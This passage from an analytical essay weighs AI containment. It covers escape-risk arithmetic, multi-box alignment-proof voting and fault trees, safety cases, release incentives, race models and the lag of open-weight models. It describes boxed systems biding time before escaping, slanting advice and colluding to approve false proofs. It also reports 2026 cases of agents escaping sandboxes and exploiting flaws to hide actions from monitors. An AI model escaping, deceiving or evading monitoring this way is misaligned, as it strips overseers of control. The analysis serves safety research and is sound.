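The yearly risk falls only if the box improves faster than the system inside it. Suppose better engineering alone would halve the risk each year, and the system's growing ability alone would double it. The two effects cancel, the risk stays at 2 per cent, and the 30-year total is 45 per cent again. If the engineers do slightly better, so that the risk falls by a tenth each year, the total never passes about 18 per cent. If they fall behind, even a very low starting risk does not help for long. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every year, the total passes one half in the thirteenth year.

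Operators have some control over this race because they choose which machine to put in the box. The hospital could keep one machine for twenty years while engineers continued to repair the box. The risk should then fall, unless the machine could improve itself. But newer machines would design better drugs, and each replacement would bring abilities the engineers had not dealt with before.

The defenders may also get more capable. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If so, the same progress that makes systems harder to contain would also strengthen containment. This is a good reason to doubt that containment must fall behind, though someone would have to make sure that the defending models did what the defenders intended.

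### What quiet years show

The formula assumes that each year's risk is independent of the others, but a box may have a lasting flaw or none at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the box is sound, with no risk, and an even chance that it has a flaw that gives the system a 4 per cent chance of escape each year. The risk in the first year is still 2 per cent, but the total over 30 years is 35 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under the formula. Thirty years without an escape would also raise the chance that the box is sound from 50 to 77 per cent.

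That calculation assumes that a system in a flawed box tries to escape at a steady rate. A system that expected to get only one attempt might behave well for decades while it looked for a reliable way out, so years without an attempt would give its guards little evidence about whether the box was secure. Guards who have never seen an alarm might also stop checking that the alarm works, which would make the box less safe.

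A system that remembers its failed escape attempts can learn from them, which makes later years more dangerous than earlier ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal to wipe an AI's memory after each job. They also cite a warning that this has many workarounds and suits only certain kinds of system.

### More than one box

The formula also works for several boxes over a single year, with *n* as the number of boxes. If twenty hospitals each run a superintelligence with a 2 per cent yearly risk of escape, the chance that at least one escapes in a year is about 33 per cent. To bring that down to 2 per cent, each hospital would need to cut its own risk to about a twentieth of its original level.

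In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) proposes keeping many superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check one another's claims to be aligned. Negozio concedes that at least one escape is more likely under this approach than when trying to align a single system, especially if the systems differ greatly.

Differences between the systems and between their boxes matter because identical systems in identical boxes would tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, either all twenty escape or none does, so the chance of at least one escape stays at 2 per cent, but any escape would release twenty superintelligences at once. Varying the systems and boxes would make a simultaneous escape much less likely but a single escape more likely. If one unconfined system is enough for a catastrophe, the hospitals should worry more about the single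 escape.

### Buying time

Even if all this is true, the best case for containment is that the box has to last only until researchers have solved alignment, perhaps with the contained system's help. At a 2 per cent risk of escape each year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over five years, compared with 45 per cent over thirty.

Imperfect containment can be well worth having on these terms. Suppose that releasing a system today would carry a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that five years of research would reduce this to 5 per cent. Even if every escape during those years led to catastrophe, waiting would reduce the total risk to about 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but waiting would also reduce the risk for a wide range of others. The benefit depends on somebody using the time to make release safer. If the research achieved nothing and the owners released the system anyway,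 the total risk would rise to about 37 per cent, because the world would also have run the risk of an escape.

Partial success is also more useful in containment than in alignment. If a box's makers hope it will hold for ten years and it holds for three, researchers still gain three years. But a superintelligence with most of the right values might be no safer than one with none of them if it lacks concern for human survival.

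Sotala and Yampolskiy report what seems to be a consensus among earlier authors that outside constraints might gain time with less advanced systems, but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones". "Useless" is too strong, since a correct proof checker would reject a false proof from any source. But the implied advice seems right that researchers should do as much of the work as they can while the systems in their boxes are still weak enough for the boxes to be reliable.

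The time a box provides also depends on how quickly rivals can catch up. If they need eighteen months, then even a box that would hold for thirty years provides only about eighteen months before somebody else can run an equally capable system without one.

### Help from inside the box

A contained system could shorten the wait by doing some of the alignment research itself. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, gives automated research a large role in solving the problem. He calls a situation dangerous if an AI that went rogue could realistically succeed. His plan starts with making the AI follow instructions in safe situations. A good box makes a situation safe in this sense, so researchers can study the system and use its work without depending on its goodwill. Eventually, though, they need it to behave well in situations where it could succeed in going rogue,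 and they cannot test that safely.

Such help is hard to trust while the system's alignment is still in question. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how even an oracle might give flawed advice. An oracle whose goal is to be as accurate as possible in the long run might slant its present answers to get more computing power, and one whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible might manipulate people into asking very simple ones. A system would have an especially strong incentive to slant its answers in alignment research, because people would use the results to decide which systems to let out.

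The decisive test of a theory of how to align a superintelligence would be to give one the freedom to do great harm. If the test failed, there might be no chance to run another. A hospital can limit the harm from a new drug by trying it on a few patients first.

Researchers can still check many smaller contributions. If the system reports a flaw in the software of its own box, engineers can reproduce and repair it. If it suggests an experiment on a small model, other laboratories can repeat it. An unaligned system might report nine flaws and hide a tenth, but the box would still have nine fewer flaws. Such help can strengthen containment and perhaps speed up research, but it isn't a complete solution that people can verify.

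Negozio doubts that people could judge a superintelligence's proof of its own alignment. The proof might be too hard for them, or the system might trick them into accepting a false one, and reading it would open a channel to the outside world. The multi-box protocol therefore has other boxed superintelligences judge the proof. They cannot communicate with people or send each other messages, but they can read submitted proofs and vote on them. Like comparing several oracles' answers, this relies on lies being hard to coordinate. Operators release a system once several others with good records have accepted its proof.

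Negozio proves that enough votes will almost certainly identify the honest systems, provided that at least two are honest. If there are ten systems and the honest ones agree with one another on at least three quarters of the votes, 500 votes identify them with more than 99 per cent probability. But the proof assumes that a dishonest system agrees with any other system exactly half the time. This is doubtful, because systems that are all trying to get out have an obvious common policy of accepting any proof that would lead to a release. They could each adopt it without communicating, and would then always agree with one another. The protocol also assumes that the boxes work, so it can use the time that containment provides but cannot extend it.

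### What a system can do and what it wants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "capability control" for boxing and other limits on what a system can do. One of these is stunting, in which developers deny a system the hardware or information it would need to become very capable. He uses "motivation selection" for shaping a system's goals, for instance by giving it human values or teaching it to work out what those values are.

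Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to giving a system good values, because control tends to weaken as the system grows more capable. Good values need not weaken, since a system that really shared human values would use its extra ability to serve them. Unless people mean to keep every superintelligence confined forever, they will eventually have to rely on the values of an unconfined one.

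Containment can still be important as a supplement to alignment. If developers think there is a 5 per cent chance that their attempt at alignment has failed, a box that would hold nine times out of ten reduces the chance of an unconfined, unaligned system to 0.5 per cent. A box is also the obvious place to keep a system while developers are still shaping its goals.

Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly think confinement has value as "a first line of defense", and they suggest developing confinement software that is cheap and easy to use. A team that built a human-level AI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, but its system might be limited enough for such software to hold it. They warn that the software could also promote a "false sense of security", because a team taking elementary precautions might think it had done its duty. They add that confinement is much less reliable if the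 makers did not design the AI with it in mind.

The warning is worth taking seriously because people who feel safe may take more risks. If a box halves the chance of escape in each experiment but makes a team confident enough to run three times as many, the total risk rises by about half. This is a reason to publish how often a box has failed in tests, so that people trust it only as much as the results justify.

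### One barrier among several

Engineers who study nuclear power plants use fault trees, diagrams of the events that would have to combine to cause an accident. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it has enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together:

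- it is possible for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent;
- people build an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the conditions because they considered many of them highly uncertain. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 64. Halving the chance that containment fails would then reduce the risk as much as halving the chance that the goals turn out unsafe, so the tree gives no reason to put alignment first. The reason to do so comes from Bostrom's view that containment becomes almost certain to fail as systems grow more capable, whereas alignment could still succeed.

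The conditions are unlikely to be independent. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a superintelligence that was able to dominate the world, so if containment fails, deterrence will probably fail too. A team with a false sense of security about its box may also work less hard on the system's goals. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes the barriers look stronger together than they are.

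Barrett and Baum use "containment" for anything that stops an AI from gaining that advantage, including limits on its self-improvement. They write that containment fails if these limits fail "or" if the measures for holding a finished superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they write that catastrophe requires both failures. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75 per cent with "or" and 25 per cent with "and". They must have meant "and", because an AI that never becomes superintelligent does not need a box built for a superintelligence.

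In the tree, those measures fail if the AI escapes or if its makers never used any. Makers might leave them out because they lack the means, expect them not to work, or want their system to gain the advantage. The tree therefore covers both halves of the argument against containment, but it describes a single project, so each additional project needs its own tree.

### Safety cases

Several industries already require a safety case, which covers all the barriers at once. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It says a safety case would ideally show that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit. That limit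 would have to cover all of a developer's training runs together, since small risks add up.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

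The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating during alignment training. They should let versions of the model still in training attack their sandboxes, the isolated environments they run in, and then fix the weaknesses the attacks reveal. The monitoring system should alert a person to misbehaviour and automatically pause the run before harm results. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that agents cannot hide what they did.

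How much it helps to combine safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that a model has a 5 per cent chance of trying to escape during a run, that an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the sandbox, and that monitors miss 20 per cent of attempts. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in a thousand. But if any model clever enough to get past the sandbox can also fool the monitors, the chance is five times as high. A good safety case would have to estimate how closely the failures are linked instead of just multiplying the three numbers.

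Monitoring must also be fast enough. Under rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and its teams were to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour may be enough to limit the damage from current agents. But a superintelligence that thought a million times faster than people, as Vinge imagined, would have more than a century of thought in that hour. OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and said that stricter security had significantly delayed its research.

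OpenAI relies most on containment early in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says developers should train frontier models without live internet access because nobody can yet fully rely on their alignment. It also says the Hugging Face attack showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. After deployment, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system, because the model then has access to much more of the world. The September guidelines do not cover deployment.

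## Why developers release systems they could contain

Containment stops protecting people once the owner releases the system. Premise 4 is that some owners will do so. This is already literally true, because developers release AI systems all the time, but most of these releases do little harm. The argument against containment therefore depends on a stronger claim, that someone who could keep a highly capable system confined will release it even though nobody has verified its alignment.

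In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a 2016 blog post that draws on his survey with Yampolskiy, Sotala gave four reasons why owners might release a system they could contain: profit or competition, moral conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. He added crime and terrorism in a 2018 post, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He also pointed out there that a released system may start with far more resources than an escaped one, which has to gather money and computers while people hunt for it. For example, a system that its owners put in charge of a large corporation can use the corporation's resources openly.

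### Profit and competition

Businesses have long automated whatever they can, because machines often cost less than people or do better work. Sotala expects this to extend to management. An AI running a company could take in more information at once than human managers can, and office politics wouldn't slow it down. Companies that kept people in charge might then lose to companies that didn't.

The same pressure tends to turn oracles into agents. Suppose the hospital's superintelligence designs an experiment in a moment, a scientist takes a day to read and approve it, and a laboratory robot takes an hour to carry it out. The hospital completes one experiment every 25 hours. A rival that lets its system control the robot directly completes 25 in the same time. To keep up, the hospital could let its scientists approve designs in batches, or let the system run low-risk experiments without approval.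 Each change would be reasonable, but after enough of them the oracle would be acting on its own.

Financial firms have already gone through this. A program that only advised a trader would be too slow for markets where prices change in a fraction of a second, so firms let programs place the orders. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in the American stock market. Two years later a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. Firms went on trading automatically, and Sotala infers that some companies will hand control to an AI despite the risk of enormous losses if the likely profit is large enough. Knight Capital at least paid for its own glitch. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no share in the profits, so an owner who thinks only of the company's money has even less reason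 for care than a trader. (An owner who expected to die in the catastrophe would have a better one.)

In war, the enemy's speed can determine how quickly a military must act. Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs her order before each possibly lethal action, and "on the loop" if she only supervises it and can step in. Sotala cites work from 2012 on the American military's aim of moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Some missile defences already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision. He grants that these systems are more automatic than autonomous, because they follow preprogrammed steps. They still show how a human check can formally remain in place after it has stopped having much effect.

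Sotala and Yampolskiy also note that in 2000 Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. This is weaker evidence, because a pilot on the ground may still make every decision for an unmanned aircraft.

Competition pushes some developers harder than others. Sotala thinks the risk of being ruined by a malfunction makes established companies more cautious than start-ups, which have less to lose and may need autonomous AI to catch up. If so, the conduct of the most careful companies is a poor guide to whether anybody will release a dangerous system, although a start-up would first need to have one.

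### Crime, conviction, confidence and desperation

Criminals may need a system that can act. A gang that stole a copy of a hospital's model to empty bank accounts would have to connect it to the banks, even if the hospital kept its own copy confined. Terrorists are harder to dissuade, because proof that a system was dangerous might deter almost any other owner but could encourage someone who wanted the damage.

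Moral conviction can also lead people to release something that others think too dangerous. Some philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and Sotala suggests that a designer might come to see an AI as something like her child, who deserves to act freely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a real example of people acting on such conviction. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. An engineer who believed that a boxed AI was suffering might feel even more strongly, because she would see releasing it as a rescue.

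A careful developer is most likely to release a system because it seems safe. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Rabbits soon became Australia's most hated pest. Austin did not knowingly take a risk, because he saw no danger.

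A developer may think a system is safe to release because it has good values or because its abilities are limited. If the system really is aligned, releasing it fulfills the purpose of the alignment work. But a developer could correctly judge that its system was mediocre at most tasks and still be wrong to release it. Sotala argues that an AI could be a grave danger without being a superintelligence if it were good enough at one thing, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people.

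Desperate people may release a system that they know to be dangerous. Sotala gives the example, from a 2012 book by Miller, of somebody who is dying or losing a war. If she cares mainly about her own survival, releasing the AI would be rational despite the terrible risk to everyone else, because even a small chance that it will save her can be better than near-certain death.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was much less selfish, but war changed his mind too. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A government might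 likewise sincerely promise in peacetime to keep a superintelligence boxed, then break that promise in a war for fear of an enemy system that turns out not to exist.

### A race between teams that all fear disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition can wear down safety even when every team wants to avoid a disaster. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

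- capability, *c*, is its skill at building AI, which chance sets anywhere from 0 to a maximum *µ*;
- safety, *s*, is the level of precaution it chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety;
- enmity, *e*, is how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, where *c* is its skill and *s* is its level of precaution. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is how much the teams mind losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When *µ*, the range of possible skill, is large, differences in skill matter more than the time a team gains by cutting corners.

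Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. Suppose two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both start with safety at 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But if it wins, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. At a 50 per cent chance of winning, that lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, which is less than the gain, so the team does better by making the cut.

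The other team has the same reason to cut safety, so both keep cutting until it reaches 0.5. They stop there because another cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.005 and lose it the same amount. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

Both teams would have been better off with complete safety, which would have given each a 50 per cent chance of building a safe AI, compared with 25 per cent at the equilibrium. But if they agreed on complete safety, either could gain by secretly reducing its own safety slightly.

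This race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability, so even the most capable team possible chooses only 0.5 and weaker teams take greater risks. The chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its safety only as high as its lead, because otherwise the rival could overtake it by taking no precautions. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

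The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and two others, all with *µ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams raises the risk if the teams know either nothing or everything about one another. If they know only their own capability, adding teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

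In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could tell how hard it would be to build such an AI. Developers now publish their models' test scores and can try one another's products, so they are probably closer to knowing everything. If so, how safely a developer worked would depend largely on how far ahead it was.

The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It reduces a long race to a single choice and gives one team the whole prize. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, because it means a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Real developers choose repeatedly and can partly observe their rivals, so each might stay careful as long as the others did. Customers and courts may also punish carelessness, which the model leaves out. The model does show that a bad outcome is possible even when every team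 wants to avoid disaster, so fear alone does not guarantee that developers will keep their systems boxed.

### Ten careful groups

Developers might release dangerous systems even without rivalry. Bostrom and colleagues describe a situation they call the unilateralist's curse, in which several groups care only about the common good and each could take a step that affects everyone. Each group estimates for itself whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, the group most likely to act is the one that has most overestimated its value.

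Suppose ten groups each have a boxed superintelligence that is not safe to release, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group releases its system is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. With fifty groups, it would be about 92 per cent. To bring the total for ten groups down to 5 per cent, each group's chance of error would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

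The errors may be linked, as with identical boxes. If all ten groups relied on a single test that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance of any mistaken release would be only 5 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, although this may not produce agreement and may spread dangerous information. They can also demand stronger evidence than they would if the choice were theirs alone. A group about to be the only one to release its system should ask why the others have not. In one of their examples, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the step looks better than neutral. With two decision-makers, each should wait until it looks better than neutral by 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, by a full standard deviation.

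A vote would help even more. If the ten groups agreed to release a system only when at least six of them thought it safe, an unsafe system would be released only if six were wrong at once. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some groups may be unable to take a step because they judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. If only capable groups could vote, a developer that gave up building superintelligence because it considered it too dangerous would have no say in whether to release one.

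Requiring all ten groups to agree could also delay a safe system. If each group had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system unsafe, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them blocked its release, in which case the hospital's patients would wait longer for their cures.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and mavericks brought about much of what people now call progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

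The historical record is an especially poor guide to the danger of releasing a superintelligence, because nobody could be left to consult a record of a mistake that killed everyone. The record therefore makes acting alone look less dangerous than it can be. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia did lasting damage, but people survived it.

The calculation also assumes that every group is trying to do what is best for everyone. Some owners will have the other motives that Sotala lists, and they make a release more likely unless something else holds them back.

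### What the companies did in 2026

Developers have already connected many agents to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number may include both escapes and the conduct of agents that were given internet access by design, so it does not measure how often releases go wrong. None of these agents is a superintelligence. Their wide use is good evidence that developers will release useful systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, but weaker evidence about what developers would do with a system they thought could cause a catastrophe.

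*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argued in the introduction to the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved, and the developer that paused could no longer do its safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to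 avoid slowing development*, one of the company's executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It drops this commitment once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, where a delay would hurt the company most.

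This is close to what the race model predicts for teams that know one another's capabilities. In that model, the leader uses its lead to take safety precautions, and takes none once a rival catches up.

The model gives less support to Anthropic's reason for staying in the race. When five teams have full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the departure of one lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent, because the remaining teams face less competition. But in the model, all the teams weigh risks in the same way. Anthropic expects the developers that carry on to be less careful than it is. If it is right, its departure could make the race more dangerous. Every developer has an interest in believing this about the others, so a judgement from somebody outside the race would be useful.

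The old commitment may also have been less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment.

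Anthropic has since softened the change. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. Anthropic could therefore pause in a close race with a careless rival, but these statements do not commit it to doing so.

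OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence that developers sometimes hold back. In August it paused a major training run over cyber risks. In September, after an agent escaped during training, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

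The repairs may not be complete. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

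The September pause shows that a leading developer will stop work, at some loss to itself, when it finds a specific fault. But the pause lasted only 11 days and applied to training and internal use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not have to take a finished product away from its customers.

Two of OpenAI's release decisions are therefore better evidence. The company has reserved the full cyber abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In late September it also shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up revenue in both cases, which counts against the view that competitive pressure always outweighs caution.

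This does not refute premise 4, which is compatible with most owners being careful most of the time. If ten developers each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous system, and decided independently, there would still be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one released it. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests turned up a problem. It would have had no such warning about a system that behaved well in tests.

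Holding a model back also becomes more expensive once a competitor sells something comparable. If a developer kept its model contained for a year while losing customers to a rival, that would be much stronger evidence against the premise than if it delayed a launch while it was still ahead.

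## Whether other builders can be stopped

Premise 5 is that others can build a highly capable system without a box. People often defend it by saying that preventing this is impossible, and they may mean any of three claims:

- No measure could ever stop any builder.
- Nothing short of worldwide enforcement could stop them all.
- Stopping them all would cost more than states will pay.

Some measures could stop some builders. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, so most of the world's companies and governments cannot do it today. Whether anything short of worldwide enforcement would be enough depends on how many builders there will be, which depends on how quickly abilities spread and training gets cheaper. Whether states would accept the burden of enforcement depends partly on what they believe about the danger.

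The argument against containment depends on the claim that stopping every builder would place a greater burden on states than they will accept. If so, somebody will be free to build an unconfined system, even if inspectors know how to prevent it. The main reason to expect a heavy burden is that enforcement would have to be worldwide. But "impossible" is then the wrong word, because states can change their minds about what they will accept.

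### How quickly others catch up

Most of the evidence on catch-up time comes from open-weight models, which outsiders can test and nobody can recall once they are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. The average lag between January 2023 and October 2025 was three months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better.

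"Not clearly better" is a generous test. Epoch resampled the benchmark results to measure the uncertainty in the scores, and counted an open model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The lag can be longer still when counted from the day an ability first appears. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored just above OpenAI's GPT-5 but was released more than eight months after it.

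In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyberattack tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

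Other estimates from 2026 fall mostly in the same range. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, also Chinese, with one from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

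Public benchmarks probably overstate how good open models are, because their makers may tune them more aggressively to the published tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. For example, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI then had models rewrite programs in another language, using an unpublished test of its own. GLM-5.2's programs passed 42 per cent of the checks, and Opus 4.8's passed 61 per cent. Epoch adds that companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, in which case the real frontier is further ahead than the tests show.

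Doubling the lag from four months to eight matters to a company that wants to patch its software before attackers get the same tools. It matters much less to a developer that hopes to keep a superintelligence boxed for five years while researchers work on alignment, because with either lag, rivals would catch up more than four years before that period ended.

The organisations that caught up were large and well funded, so these lags do not show how soon a university or a criminal gang could train such a model. But once somebody publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), the gang does not have to train anything. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year or less. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security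 fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, and AISI notes that anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards.

Companies can still choose whether to publish a model's weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. The delay was fairly short, since by mid-October Epoch was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. But it shows that a government wanting to slow the spread of a dangerous ability could start with a few companies' decisions to publish.

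### Cheaper training

Even if nobody published weights, more builders would gradually be able to afford to train a given kind of model, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a fall of about 65% a year.

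If the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a thousandfold fall takes

ln 1000 ÷ ln *g* years.

At a rate of threefold a year, this takes about 6.3 years. At sixfold, which is slightly beyond the fast end of the range, it takes about 3.9 years, and at the slow end it takes nearly twelve.

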